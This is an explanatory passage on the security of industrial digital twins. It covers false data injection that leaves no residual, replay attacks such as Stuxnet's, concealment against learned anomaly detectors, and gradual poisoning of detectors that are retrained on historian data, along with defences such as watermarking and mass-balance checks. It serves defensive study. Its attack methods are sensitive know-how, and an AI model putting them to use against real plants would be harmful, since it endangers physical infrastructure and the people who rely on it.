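**Randomized smoothing** changes how the classifier makes its decision. The software makes many copies of the input, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all, and returns the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation σ and a share p of noisy copies gets the winning label, then no change smaller than the following radius can alter the result:

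radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a fraction p of a bell-shaped distribution lies. For p = 0.9 it is about 1.28. With noise of 4 millimetres on each of the tank's level readings, the radius is about 5.1 millimetres. An attacker could not change the label by altering one reading by less than that, or ten readings by less than about 1.6 millimetres each. This guarantee is a form of certification because it covers every change within the radius, including those from attacks that nobody has invented yet.

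The software can only estimate p from a sample of copies, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. Using more copies can reduce that chance. A thousand predictions at 2 milliseconds each would take two seconds if run one after another. That delay would not matter for the water tank, but it would be too long for fast machinery unless the computer processed many copies at once.

The guarantee also covers only whether the label stays the same, not whether it is correct. It does not apply if an intruder replaces one reading with a very different value, as Roy and colleagues' search could do. Patterson and colleagues' detector raised an alarm when they added noise to three channels, so smoothing with that much noise could cause constant false alarms unless engineers first retrained the detector on noisy data.

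**Sensitivity penalties** discourage the model from depending too strongly on its inputs. During training, the software adds an extra term to the loss:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × (sum of all s²)

As before, s measures how strongly an input affects the output, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Computing s requires extra gradient calculations during training but does not slow predictions. Roy and colleagues suggest a version that also spreads the sensitivity over more inputs, so that an attacker with access to one or two sensors would have less influence.

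Making a classifier's weights smaller may not protect it at all. If every weight in the linear example were halved, the attacker could move the score by only 0.5, but the faulty machine's score would also fall from 0.5 to 0.25. The penalty helps when it removes the model's dependence on inputs it does not need, but it cannot safely remove a dependence that exists in the equipment. If the real flow changes sharply with the inlet speed, an accurate surrogate's predictions must change sharply too. Roy and colleagues offer a mathematical proof along these lines, showing that an accurate model of a sensitive system is also sensitive.

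There is little evidence on how well defenses against these input changes work in a digital twin. Spirito and Lamb recommend adversarial training but did not test it. Roy and colleagues propose sensitivity penalties and formal verification, which proves a limit on the error for a defined range of inputs, but they leave testing to later work.

They also suggest combining several different models, arguing that an attack on one rarely fools another. Their results support this for S-DeepONet. The single-input attacks designed for it pushed its error above 30% in 83% of cases, but did the same to the other models in at most 6%. However, the attacks designed for NOMAD succeeded in 36% of cases against S-DeepONet, compared with 9% against NOMAD itself. If all the models in a group receive the same false reading, they may all be wrong.

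Tests of these defences should use more than one kind of attack. A defence can make gradients less informative without making the model any safer, so a gradient attack would fail even though the model was still vulnerable. The results for POD-DeepONet show how large the difference between attacks can be even without a defence.

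## False data that agree with the twin's own model

Evasion depends on how a trained model responds to changes in its input, but false data injection can deceive even a twin whose model is perfectly accurate. The attacker replaces or alters measurements before the virtual counterpart receives them. The water tank's twin checks for false data by comparing measurements with its model, so it can detect only data that disagree with the model. If the false readings fit a state the tank could really be in, the residuals look normal.

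### A false state that leaves no residual

The best-known account of this problem comes from power grids. A grid's control centre cannot directly measure everything it needs to know, so it estimates the grid's state from meters that report power flows. In a simplified linear model, the readings and the state are related by:

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of m meter readings, x is the list of n unknown state variables, and e is the list of meter errors. H is a table of fixed numbers that give the effect of each state variable on each reading. It follows from the layout of the grid and the electrical properties of its lines. There are at least as many meters as unknowns. The software finds the state that best fits the readings:

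x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

W gives more weight to the more accurate meters. The software then computes the residuals, z − Hx̂, and raises an alarm if their overall size exceeds a threshold.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed how false readings can always pass this check. Suppose an attacker wants to shift the estimated state by some error c, and adds a = Hc to the readings. The new estimate is:

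(HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + (HᵀWH)⁻¹(HᵀWH)c = x̂ + c

The new residuals are:

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The estimate moves by exactly c, and the residuals do not change. If the genuine readings would have passed the check, the false ones pass too. A stricter threshold does not help, because it would reject the genuine readings just as often.

Suppose the water tank has two equally accurate level sensors. The level is the only unknown and each sensor measures it directly, so H is a column of two ones and the best estimate is the average of the readings. Both sensors read 700 millimetres. If an attacker raises one reading by 50, the estimate becomes 725 and the residuals are 25 and −25, far larger than sensor noise would produce. If the attacker raises both by 50, the estimate becomes 750 and both residuals are zero.

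This check uses one set of readings at a time. The tank's twin also predicts each reading from the last, so a sudden jump of 50 millimetres would still reveal the attack unless the attacker also reported enough inflow to account for it. In this tank, that jump equals 0.1 cubic metres of water. To account for it over three minutes, the attacker would have to report an inflow 2.0 cubic metres an hour too high. If the false rise took an hour, the error would need to be only 0.1 cubic metres an hour.

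### How many meters an attacker needs

Liu and colleagues proved that, with m meters and n unknowns, a hidden attack always exists if the attacker controls more than m − n meters. The remaining meters are then too few to determine the unknowns, so the attacker can choose a false state that agrees with their readings. With two level sensors and one unknown, m − n is 1, so the attacker needs both sensors.

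In a large grid, an attacker can need to alter a much smaller share of the meters, because each reading depends on only a few nearby state variables. In simulations of a standard test grid with 300 junctions and 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues could usually put a specific error into one state variable by altering 10 well-chosen meters. But when they picked 30% of the meters at random, a hidden attack of any kind was possible in about 60% of trials on this grid, and in about 10% on a smaller grid with 118 junctions.

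The same mathematics suggests a defence. If the secure meters can determine the whole state by themselves, no hidden attack is possible. For the tank, securing one of the two level sensors would be enough.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge several obstacles to a real attack. The attacker must know H, which is normally available only in control centres and changes whenever maintenance or a breakdown alters the grid's layout. Many meters are inside guarded substations. The linear model is an approximation that becomes less accurate for large grids, and experienced operators may notice that something is wrong. The researchers tested their attacks only in simulation.

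### What a tolerance permits

Every practical check has to tolerate some error, and an attacker can use that tolerance. Suppose the two-sensor check raises an alarm only if a residual exceeds 12 millimetres. An attacker who controls one sensor can raise its reading by 24 millimetres, which moves the estimate by 12 without triggering it. Liu and colleagues showed that an attacker who controls too few meters for a fully hidden attack can still use the tolerance to introduce some error, but only up to a fixed limit.

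That limit applies to one set of readings. When a check concerns a rate of change, a small permitted error can add up over time. Suppose the tank's twin has no classifier, only a flow-balance check. It compares the change in the reported level with the difference between the flow meters' readings, and ignores discrepancies of up to 0.3 cubic metres an hour because the meters are imperfect. If the tank's base is 2 square metres, the check allows an error in the reported level to grow by up to 150 millimetres an hour.

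The water is at 650 millimetres, the middle of the safe range. The inflow is 2.3 cubic metres an hour and the outflow is 2.0, so the level is rising by 150 millimetres an hour. An intruder makes the level sensor report 650 continuously. The flow readings show a gain of 0.3 cubic metres an hour and the level readings show none, but this discrepancy is exactly at the tolerance, so no alarm sounds. Because the reported level stays at 650, the twin does not lower the inflow, and the real level reaches the 800-millimetre limit after an hour.

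Adding up the discrepancies would expose this attack, since after an hour they amount to 150 millimetres of missing water. But even without an attack, a flow meter that is off by 0.1 cubic metres an hour would produce the same total in three hours. Engineers therefore subtract an allowance from each discrepancy before adding it, and an attacker who falsifies the readings slowly enough can stay within that allowance. An attacker who could change the tank's base area in the twin's files would defeat the check by corrupting the model instead of the readings.

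### Replay, ramps, scaling and coordinated falsification

*Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (Mogollon Gutierrez, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of false data. The examples here apply them to the tank.

| Kind | What the twin receives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Old genuine readings | The level record from a quiet hour yesterday |
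| Slow ramp | Genuine readings plus an error that grows to a set size | A level reading that becomes 1 millimetre more wrong every three minutes |
| Scaling | Genuine readings multiplied by a constant | An inflow of 2.4 reported as 1.92 |
| Coordinated | Several readings altered to fit one invented state | Both level sensors and both flow meters changed together |

The scaled inflow would fail even the tolerant flow-balance check, because it is 0.48 cubic metres an hour too low. A ramp is harder to detect, because the error added from one reading to the next is smaller than the noise. Coordinated falsification is the equivalent of a = Hc and requires both wide access and a model of the equipment.

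An attacker can replay recorded sensor data with access to the system but no model of it. The most famous case is Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. According to *Dynamic Watermarking* (2016), Stuxnet recorded 21 seconds of sensor values before each attack and repeated them in a loop while the centrifuges ran at destructive speeds. Alarm software and control-room staff therefore received normal readings.

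In *Detecting integrity attacks on control systems using robust physical watermarking*, Weerakkody, Mo and Sinopoli (2014) point out that old readings from a steady process are statistically correct, so they can pass ordinary detectors. Replaying them works less well when the process keeps changing. If the tank's twin has just lowered the inflow and expects the level to fall, a recording of a rising level will soon produce large residuals.

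#### Hiding from a learned detector

A learned detector has no explicit H, but it learns how readings normally relate. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) tests whether an attacker can satisfy those learned relationships. The main target was an autoencoder, which raises an alarm when it cannot rebuild its input accurately. The data came from two water distribution systems, a simulation with 43 variables (BATADAL) and a physical testbed with 82 (WADI).

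Without concealment, the detector flagged 60% of the time steps under attack in BATADAL and 68% in WADI. Replaying all the readings reduced these figures to 0% and 7%. Replaying only some of the BATADAL readings often caused more alarms, because old values from some sensors clashed with current values from the rest.

When Erba and colleagues replayed readings from only the BATADAL sensors attached to a single controller, the share of flagged time steps fell from 60% to 36%. Their results therefore only partly support their conclusion that replay fails unless the attacker controls at least 95% of the readings.

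False readings that fit the learned relationships required much less access. An attacker with full knowledge of the detector cut its detection rate in WADI from 68% to 12% by altering 4 of the 82 sensors. An attacker who had only recordings of normal operation, and who altered every reading, cut the rate to 31%. In a live trial on the WADI testbed, the detector caught four of five physical manipulations when nobody concealed them and none when the researchers applied either method to all the readings.

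### Watermarks in the commands

Physical watermarking relies on the fact that recorded sensor readings cannot respond to what the twin is doing now. The defender adds a small, secret random signal to the commands and checks whether the sensor readings show its effect. *Physical Authentication of Control Systems* (Mo, Weerakkody and Sinopoli, 2015) discusses how to design such signals to detect counterfeit sensor readings.

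On the water tank, the twin could randomly set the inflow 0.2 cubic metres an hour above or below the intended value every three minutes. Over three minutes, this raises or lowers the water by an extra 5 millimetres. One reading isn't enough to detect this reliably, because the sensor's own errors are about 4 millimetres. But the twin can average the extra changes over an hour, or 20 readings, counting each as positive if it matches the random choice and negative if it doesn't. The average should be close to 5 millimetres for genuine readings, and typically within 2 millimetres of zero for a recording, which reflects earlier random choices.

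This works only if the attacker doesn't know the random signal. An intruder on the twin's server might see every command and add the expected 5 millimetres to the recording. In *Secure Control of Networked Cyber-Physical Systems*, Satchidanandan and Kumar have the actuator add the signal instead, so that an attacker who controls a sensor doesn't know the signal's value. For a simplified plant with one input and one output, they claim that such an attacker could not distort the sensor's readings significantly without being detected.

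The averaging test for the tank does not catch every kind of false data. If an attacker adds a slow ramp to genuine readings, the altered readings still contain the effect of the coin tosses, and the average remains near 5. Watermarking also causes a slight, constant disturbance to the process. That hardly matters for a water tank, but it could matter for a process that needs precise control.

Watermarking is an example of what Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues call active detection, in which the defender alters the system to expose attacks that passive monitoring would miss. They also discuss a moving target, in which the defender keeps changing how the system behaves so that an attacker's knowledge of H goes out of date. Both methods must act on the physical system, so a digital shadow with no command link cannot use them.

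### A detector with a known false-alarm rate

Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues studied a system of that kind in Melbourne, where automatic counters report how many pedestrians pass each hour. They built a twin that estimates the flow of people on every street in the area. The twin has no command link, so under the strict classification it is a digital shadow.

The alarm threshold was chosen by conformal prediction. The tank's threshold of 3 standard deviations gives a false-alarm rate of about 1.1% only if its residuals are independent and bell-shaped, as was assumed. Conformal prediction doesn't require the scores' distribution to have a particular shape. Suppose engineers have 199 scores from normal operation and want a false-alarm rate of 1%. They sort the scores and set the threshold at the 198th smallest. A new normal score is equally likely to fall into any of 200 places in the order,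 and only the top two are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 2 in 200, or 1%.

The argument relies on the scores being exchangeable, meaning that the new score could equally have been any of the old ones. A city's scores are not exchangeable, because pedestrian numbers change with the seasons. The ordinary conformal threshold gave false alarms in 2.4% of hours, against a target of 1%. The researchers also tried an adaptive version, which raises the threshold a little after each alarm and lowers it a little after each quiet hour. Its false alarm rate was 1.1%, compared with 4.7% for a fixed limit of three standard deviations.

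The guarantee covers only false alarms, not how many attacks the detector will miss. A threshold that rises after each alarm might also rise during an attack until the detector stops flagging the false data. When the pandemic cut pedestrian numbers by about 90%, the adaptive detector flagged 42% of hours in the first month, but its alarm rate settled after 19 days. It would presumably adjust to a long-lasting attack in the same way.

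#### How much a conservation law helps

After filtering, the study had 58 counters for a network of 9,842 street segments, counting each direction separately. These are far too few to determine the flow on every segment, so an attacker can invent many different sets of flows that fit the readings. The twin narrows the choice by requiring that people who walk into a junction also walk out of it, apart from those who use entrances, stations and car parks. This conservation rule adds about 4,000 equations, roughly one for each junction. The detector's score combines the difference between predicted and reported counts with the extent to which the estimated flows break the rule.

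The researchers simulated attacks on recorded data from 2023 and 2024. They gave the attacker full knowledge of the twin and used gradients to search for the most damaging false counts that would not set off the alarm. Without the conservation rule, an attacker who controlled one counter could make the twin assign up to 9.4% of pedestrian traffic to the wrong streets. The rule lowered that maximum to 4.3%, a reduction of 54%. With 20 counters, about a third of the total, the maximum was 62.8% without the rule, and the rule reduced it by only 19%. A better search might find more damaging attacks.

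In another test, the researchers replaced the street map with a network that linked nearby points. The detector still caught simple attacks almost as well, but it lost most of its protection against the worst-case attack. That protection therefore comes from the real street layout, which an attacker's invented flows have to fit.

The study also measured how long the detector took to raise an alarm when the attacker controlled five counters. For coordinated falsification, the median was 31 hours with the conservation rule and 95 hours without it, while the best rival detector took 93 hours. The median was 15 hours for replay and 79 hours for a ramp that grew over 30 days, and 26% of the ramps were still undetected after a week.

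These delays are easier to judge against what chance would produce. At a false-alarm rate of 1.1% an hour, a detector that ignored its input and raised alarms at random would catch half of all attacks within 63 hours and miss only 16% in a week. Real false alarms tend to come in clusters, so such a detector would do somewhat worse than this. Even so, there is little sign that the twin detected the slow ramp at all, and Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues call it effectively invisible to every method they tried. The rival detectors' results on coordinated falsification also look no better than chance. The 31-hour delay does look like real detection, although an attacker could do a lot in that time.

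The study covers one city, and it assumes that nobody tampered with the normal data used to set the threshold.

### Errors that persist

Kampourakis, Gkioulos and Katsikas (2026), in *Digital Twin Degradation*, look for residuals that persist over time and ask whether a detector still works when its twin receives late or incomplete data. Their twin is a neural network that learned normal behaviour from the previous 50 time steps of sensor and actuator data. It predicts the sensor readings 1, 3, 5 and 10 steps ahead, and a statistical model scores how unusual the residuals are.

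The detector then keeps a running total, a method known as CUSUM, short for cumulative sum:

new total = max(0, old total + score − allowance)

The score is measured in standard deviations from its normal average, the allowance is 0.05, and the detector raises an alarm when the total exceeds 3. A similar total tracks unusually low scores. Each alarm lasts 10 steps, and the detector cannot raise another for the next 50.

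Kampourakis and colleagues tested this on recorded data from the SWaT water treatment testbed, the HAI industrial control testbed, and BATADAL. They counted an attack as detected if at least one alarm sounded during it. In the delayed condition, the twin's data arrived 10 steps late.

| Data | Twin's input | Attacks detected | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | On time | 35 of 35 | 1.38% |
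| SWaT | Delayed | 35 of 35 | 1.65% |
| HAI | On time | 48 of 50 | 0.48% |
| HAI | Delayed | 49 of 50 | 1.67% |
| BATADAL | On time | 2 of 5 | 0.50% |
| BATADAL | Delayed | 4 of 5 | 1.67% |

Detection on HAI and BATADAL seems to improve when the twin's data are late, but the false-alarm rates suggest that the detector was simply sounding as often as its settings allowed. An alarm and the pause after it take 60 time steps, so a new alarm can begin on at most one step in 60, or 1.67%. If the reported rate is the share of normal time steps on which an alarm began, the detector reached this limit in both cases. It would then have "detected" any attack that lasted at least 60 time steps, whatever the data showed. This explanation is simpler than the one Kampourakis and colleagues suggest, which is that delay can make the inconsistencies caused by an attack more visible.

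The perfect score on SWaT may have the same cause. The false-alarm rates on SWaT correspond to one alarm every 61 to 72 steps, and the average detection delay was 22 to 26 steps, about what regular alarms would produce by chance. With an allowance of 0.05 and a threshold of 3, even normally distributed noise would push one of the totals past the threshold after about 10 steps on average. The HAI result when data arrived on time is more encouraging, since false alarms began only about once every 200 steps, but its value depends on how long the attacks lasted.

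None of the attacks in these datasets was designed to deceive this detector, so the study does not show how well the detector would handle a ramp or a coordinated falsification that kept the scores within the allowance.

### Wear, weather or attack

After a correct alarm, the operator still has to work out what caused it. *Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Abed, 2026) describes a simulation of four oil wells with 15 instruments, which sent their readings through three network gateways. The classifier chooses between four labels: normal, fault, environment and attack. The choice matters because a worn sensor needs a technician, readings affected by heat or dust may need correcting, and an attack may require isolating a gateway.

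The twin checks 12 physical relationships, such as whether the flows from the four wells add up to the flow in the shared pipe. The researchers fitted these relationships to normal data only. They then trained the classifier on the residuals and other features from six-hour windows.

Macro-F1 combines missed cases and wrong labels into a score from 0 to 1 for each label, then averages the scores over the four labels. The classifier's macro-F1 was about 0.82 on windows where the disturbance was large enough to see. Without any twin, it scored about 0.58. Adding a learned twin to the physical one made almost no difference.

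The detector caught every simulated attack in the main test, with a median delay of 1.7 hours. But the classifier labelled only 42% of the attacks correctly when the alarm first sounded, and 73% six hours later. Some of these errors are unavoidable, because a single sensor drifting through wear can produce the same readings as one an attacker is slowly altering.

Acting on the most likely label could therefore be worse than having no labels. Under invented costs that made missing an attack very expensive, this policy cost an average of 8.80 units per episode, compared with 4.28 for treating every alarm as an attack. Sending doubtful cases to a human analyst reduced the cost to 3.18, and waiting six hours before deciding reduced it to 2.56. These figures assume that the analyst resolves 95% of the attacks under review and that waiting costs nothing. If an attack does damage every hour, the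 damage during the wait could easily exceed the savings.

The system also depended heavily on the site. When the researchers moved it unchanged to a new simulated oilfield, macro-F1 fell to 0.15 and false alarms rose to about one every two days. Refitting the twin to normal data from the new site brought macro-F1 back to 0.83. The study used no field data, and a real oilfield might be harder to fit because the simulated ones all obeyed the same equations.

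Aljumaily and colleagues also simulated an attacker who knew the twin's equations and altered seven sensors together to keep the physical residuals near zero. The detector raised an alarm in 45% of these episodes, compared with about 8% expected by chance, but the classifier labelled only 2% of them as attacks. The researchers think the alarms probably occurred because their simulated attacker ignored how slowly the wellheads warm and cool. An attacker who allowed for this would presumably set off fewer alarms.

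## Corrupting the data and files a twin is built from

A false reading can do damage long after it arrives, because the historian stores it with the genuine readings and engineers may later use those records to retrain the twin's models. Corrupting a model's training data is called poisoning, and it can make the model give wrong outputs even when every new reading is genuine.

If engineers train a model once and never change it, an attacker has to poison the data before training ends. A twin rarely offers that protection, because the machine it represents changes. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026) lists ageing equipment, degrading sensors and new process settings among the causes of concept drift, a change in the relationship between a model's inputs and the correct output. In *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack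 Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020) cite research in which a detector trained on one dataset from an industrial testbed was useless on a newer dataset from the same testbed.

Engineers therefore retrain the twin on new data from the same sensors that an attacker may be able to reach. Retraining can also be automatic. In *Towards a Robust Transport Network With Self-adaptive Network Digital Twin* (2025), the twin of a computer network starts retraining on stored records whenever software detects drift, then archives its old parameters and loads the new ones. An engineer could restore an earlier version from the archive, but only after someone noticed that the new one was bad.

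### Records, triggers, model files and definitions

Poisoning the historian requires no access to the model. An attacker can alter stored measurements, change the labels on past faults, or send false readings for the historian to store. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) treats data poisoning as more realistic than changing a model's parameters directly, because the attacker needs to influence only the data.

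A backdoor is a hidden response to a particular pattern in the input, called a trigger. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) describes a version in which the attacker cannot change labels. The attacker adds the trigger to harmless training samples, so the model learns to associate it with harmlessness and may later label malware that carries it as harmless. The model should still perform well on inputs without the trigger, so an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the backdoor. For the water tank, the trigger might be a slight ripple in the outflow reading that appears in many records labelled "normal". An attacker could reproduce the ripple during a real leak.

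Someone who can edit the model files doesn't have to wait for retraining. Raising the threshold of the tank's classifier from 3 to 30 would immediately silence almost every alarm. But comparing the edited file with the one the engineers approved would expose the change. The same check wouldn't detect successful poisoning, because the installed file would be the one they approved.

Software creates twins of a type of object from a file called a twin definition, so if the definition is counterfeit, the twins are flawed from the start. Voas and colleagues expect software to draw on libraries of reusable definitions, so one false entry, such as a wrong maximum pressure for a pump, could end up in many twins.

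### How quickly a twin should adapt

The heat exchanger from earlier shows why the speed of updating is a difficult choice. Over a year, deposits made its oil 6°C hotter than the surrogate model predicted. Suppose the twin stores a normal value for this difference, starting at zero. Each day it compares the latest difference with the normal value. If they are within 4°C of each other, it accepts the new data and updates:

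new normal = old normal + rate × (today's difference − old normal)

Otherwise it raises an alarm and learns nothing from that day.

An attacker who controls the outlet sensor wants the twin to accept readings that are much too low, so that the oil can overheat unnoticed. The quickest method is to report a difference 4°C below the normal value every day, the largest deviation the twin will accept. The table compares four ways of updating, assuming that the deposits add 0.5°C a month, except that the attacker's times ignore the deposits.

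| How the twin updates | Effect of ordinary deposits | Time for the attacker to lower the normal value by 8°C |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Constant alarms after 8 months | Impossible |
| Averages all past days equally, starting with 100 clean days | Constant alarms after about 13 months | About 640 days |
| Moves 1% of the way each day | Normal value lags by 1.6°C | 200 days |
| Moves 10% of the way each day | Normal value lags by 0.2°C | 20 days |

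The alarms become constant because the twin rejects the data that would let it catch up. Even a moderate lag causes more false alarms. If the daily difference has a standard deviation of 1.33°C, a limit of 4°C gives about one false alarm a year with no lag and about one a month with a lag of 1.6°C. Faster updating removes these false alarms but lets the attacker finish in 20 days.

*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) gives a general proof that, against a detector that weights all past data equally, the attacker's effort grows exponentially with the shift they want. In the example, lowering the normal value by another 4°C would take about three and a half more years with equal averaging, but only 100 more days at the 1% rate. However, equal averaging also stops the twin from following the wear.

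The attacker also has to keep sending false readings once the normal value has reached −8°C, because a genuine difference of zero is then 8°C away from normal and will set off the alarm. A neural network restricts the attacker less than a single average does, because it can learn to accept both the genuine readings and the false ones.

### Poisoning a detector through one sensor

Kravchik and colleagues tested this on an autoencoder detector that engineers regularly retrain on any new data that raises no alarm. Their attacker controls one sensor and knows the detector's parameters and retraining schedule. The poisoned readings must not set off an alarm, and the retrained detector must accept both the planned attack and genuine data.

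The simpler of their two methods moves the false data halfway from their present values towards the planned attack. If that would cause an alarm, it tries a smaller step. After each retraining, the detector tolerates slightly more, so the next step can go further.

They used recorded data from SWaT, the water treatment testbed, and chose seven attacks that falsify a tank's level to make it overflow or run dry. The simpler method concealed all seven when the detector examined two readings at a time, and six when it examined 10, 20 or 30 together.

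Kravchik and colleagues set the detector's alarm threshold higher than necessary, which made the detector easier to poison. The threshold was 0.2 for four of the attacks and 0.1 for the other three, on a scale where normal data span a range of 1. They found that a threshold as low as 0.05 would have caused no false alarms on this dataset. With lower thresholds, the attacker needed more poisoned data and some attacks failed. The attacker often needed more poisoned data than there had been training data, which would give operators a long time to notice a problem.

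*Can't Boil This Frog* (2020), an earlier paper that used the same two methods, reported the opposite result, with the autoencoder resisting poisoning for all ten relevant SWaT attacks. The researchers added the poison to the existing training data, whereas Kravchik and colleagues combined it with only the most recent part. Dropping the older data may have made poisoning easier, as it does for the heat exchanger. But Kravchik and colleagues report that mixing the data another way required more poison without changing their overall findings. They also reconstructed the attacks from normal recordings, which may explain the difference instead.

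Software that detects drift may be poor at noticing poisoning, even though manipulated data, like worn sensors, can make a twin diverge from its process, as Kampourakis and colleagues point out. *Online AutoML* (2026) tested classifiers that learn continuously from the network traffic of connected devices. None of the drift alarms coincided with a poisoned sample when the attacker changed labels. When the attacker added noise, one model raised 24 drift alarms in one test, only one of which coincided with a poisoned sample.

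### BALLAST: a twin that approves network changes

Machines in a plant usually have fixed network addresses, so an intruder has unlimited time to map them. Changing the addresses regularly makes the map outdated, but a badly timed change can delay a command to a valve. *BALLAST* (Mogollon-Gutierrez, Homaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a learned twin of the SWaT plant to decide whether each proposed change is safe. The twin and its safety rules together form a classifier that approves or blocks an action.

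The twin is a neural network trained on five days of normal records. It uses the last 50 seconds of data to forecast the next 10. One tank's level must stay between 500 and 800 millimetres, and the software approves a change to the addresses only if the forecast is between about 541 and 759. This margin allows for forecasting errors and any disturbance the change causes. The forecast must also be physically possible, given how fast the tank can fill and drain.

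Without poisoning, the system had no safety violations in 50 simulated half-hour runs, so with 95% confidence the true rate is below 5.8% of runs. The closest comparable system, which had no twin, had five violations. BALLAST also cut the share of an intruder's probes reaching a live machine from 99.5% to 14.8%.

Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues then let an attacker poison 10% of the historian records used for retraining. If retraining used as much data as the original training, the poisoned share would be 12 hours of readings. An attack succeeded if the poisoned twin approved a change that took the plant outside its safe limits. The success rate over 100 trials was 78.5% without a defence and 12.1% with one.

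A hundred trials that each succeed or fail can only give whole-number percentages, but the paper reports rates of 78.5% and 12.1% without explaining the fractions. It also doesn't describe how the researchers designed the poisoned records, so it is hard to judge whether a more careful attacker would do better. If about 12 of the 100 attacks got past the defence, the 95% confidence interval for the attack's success rate would be roughly 6% to 20%.

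#### The mass-balance check

The defence adds a flow-balance check like the water tank's, which involves no learning. It calculates:

imbalance = | rate of change of volume − inflow + outflow |

The software works out the flows from the commands sent to the valve and pump, and checks them against a flow meter. The inflow is 2.5 cubic metres an hour when the valve is open, and the outflow is 1.8 when the pump is running. The software tolerates an imbalance of up to 0.35.

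One rule raises an alarm if the twin and the sensors agree but the imbalance is too large. They agree if they differ by less than 5% of the safe range, which is 15 millimetres for this tank. When this alarm is raised, someone has probably falsified the sensor data and the twin has learned to predict the false values.

Suppose the tank has a base of 2 square metres, as in the earlier examples. With the valve open and the pump running, its level should rise by 350 millimetres an hour, a gain of 0.7 cubic metres. If the sensor and the poisoned twin both show a rise of 100 millimetres, the apparent gain is only 0.2 cubic metres. The imbalance is 0.5 cubic metres, so the alarm sounds. If they both show 200 millimetres, the imbalance is 0.3 cubic metres and no alarm sounds.

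The other rule applies when the twin disagrees with the sensors but the water balances, which probably means the twin is wrong. An outdated model produces the same pattern, so the rule raises an alarm only if the disagreement develops within an hour. The researchers treat a slower change as a maintenance problem. An attacker could exploit this by spreading the poison over several rounds of retraining, so that its effect looked like ageing.

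If either rule raises an alarm, the software keeps the current addresses and alerts the operator. Neither rule applies when the twin disagrees with the sensors and the water also fails to balance. Crude false readings could easily cause both at once, although Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues list random false values among the attacks their defence covers.

#### What the BALLAST results leave out

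The researchers exclude an attacker who knows the balance equation and falsifies the sensor readings and command records together so that the false data balance. The rule used when the twin agrees with the sensors would never raise an alarm during this attack. They argue that the attack requires full access to the historian and the control logic. However, the attacker they do consider can already poison the historian and inject network traffic, and the software reads the valve and pump commands from that traffic, so the exclusion seems to favour the defence.

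They also assume that the model file is trustworthy. A security chip checks the file when the computer starts, a process called attestation, and would detect a change to the parameters. But the check can't show whether an approved model was trained on poisoned data. Changes made after startup could also go unnoticed until the next restart.

To study wear, Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues changed the twin's figures for the pump and valve and left the simulated plant unchanged. They found one violation in 50 runs when the pump's efficiency was off by 10%, and five when they combined several kinds of wear. They conclude that the twin needs retraining once the drift exceeds about 15%, which brings back the opportunity for poisoning. They did not test the mass-balance check on a worn plant. A pump delivering 20% less than its nominal flow would by itself create an imbalance of 0.36, enough to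 cause a false alarm unless the flow meter corrected the figure.

All the tests ran on an emulated network connected to a simulator. The researchers expect preliminary results from industrial controllers in early 2027.

They acknowledge but did not test a simpler rule, which would allow address changes only when the current readings are well inside the safe range. A change disturbs the network for tens of milliseconds, whereas the tank's level takes minutes to respond, so a 10-second forecast may add little. A fixed rule would also have no training data to poison.

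### Which defences cover which entry points

| Defence | Entry point covered | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Attested model files | Model files on the twin's computer | Poison learned before approval |
| Published hashes | Definitions and other files in storage or transit | Errors in the original file |
| Data provenance | Historian records after storage | False readings from the sensor |
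| Independently built second twin | One twin's model, definition or training data | False data that both twins use |
| Mass-balance check | Sensor data and twins that contradict the physics | False data that balance |

A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and even a small change to the file almost certainly produces a different code. To guard against counterfeiting, Voas and colleagues suggest publishing the hash of each twin definition so that users can check their copies. Since an attacker might also change the web page that lists the hashes, they propose storing them in a blockchain, a shared record designed to prevent changes to past entries. Engineers could also compare definitions and twins with copies kept in separate places, such as offline backups, and restore them from those copies.

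Hashes suit definitions because a published definition should stay the same. Retraining is meant to change a model, so engineers would have to approve a new hash each time. If the training data were poisoned, they would be approving a poisoned model.

Data provenance is a record of where data came from and who has changed them. Zemskov and colleagues recommend keeping an accurate history from the moment the data are created, together with tamper-proof logs, because any later change could make the data unreliable. These measures would expose an intruder who rewrote last month's records in the historian, but they would not help if the level sensor had sent false values, because the historian would have recorded those values accurately.

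The independently built twins and voting program that Voas and colleagues suggest could also expose poisoning that affects only one twin. If two twins disagree, something is wrong, but it isn't clear which one to trust, so a majority vote needs at least three. The twins also need independent training data, because three different neural networks trained on the same poisoned historian could all learn the same error.

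Combining detectors that differ in design can still make the attacker's work harder. On artificial signals, Kravchik and colleagues ran two detectors together, one that examined 2 readings at a time and another that examined 22. The attacker needed 62 batches of poisoned data to conceal a large attack from both, compared with at most 8 for either detector alone.

*Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* recommends validating an updated model before it enters the decision loop. This protects against poisoning only if the validation data are clean. For the water tank, a technician could measure the level by hand once a week and keep the results outside the historian. Fifty measurements a year would be too few to train a twin, but they could show that a retrained twin no longer matched the tank.

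## How a wrong output reaches the physical side

False readings and poisoned models can make a classifier return the wrong label. The label causes damage only when a machine or a person acts on it, or fails to act because of it. The twin may automatically send a command based on the label, an operator may trust a false display, or engineers may leave a worn part in service because the twin labels it healthy.

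### From a label to a physical effect

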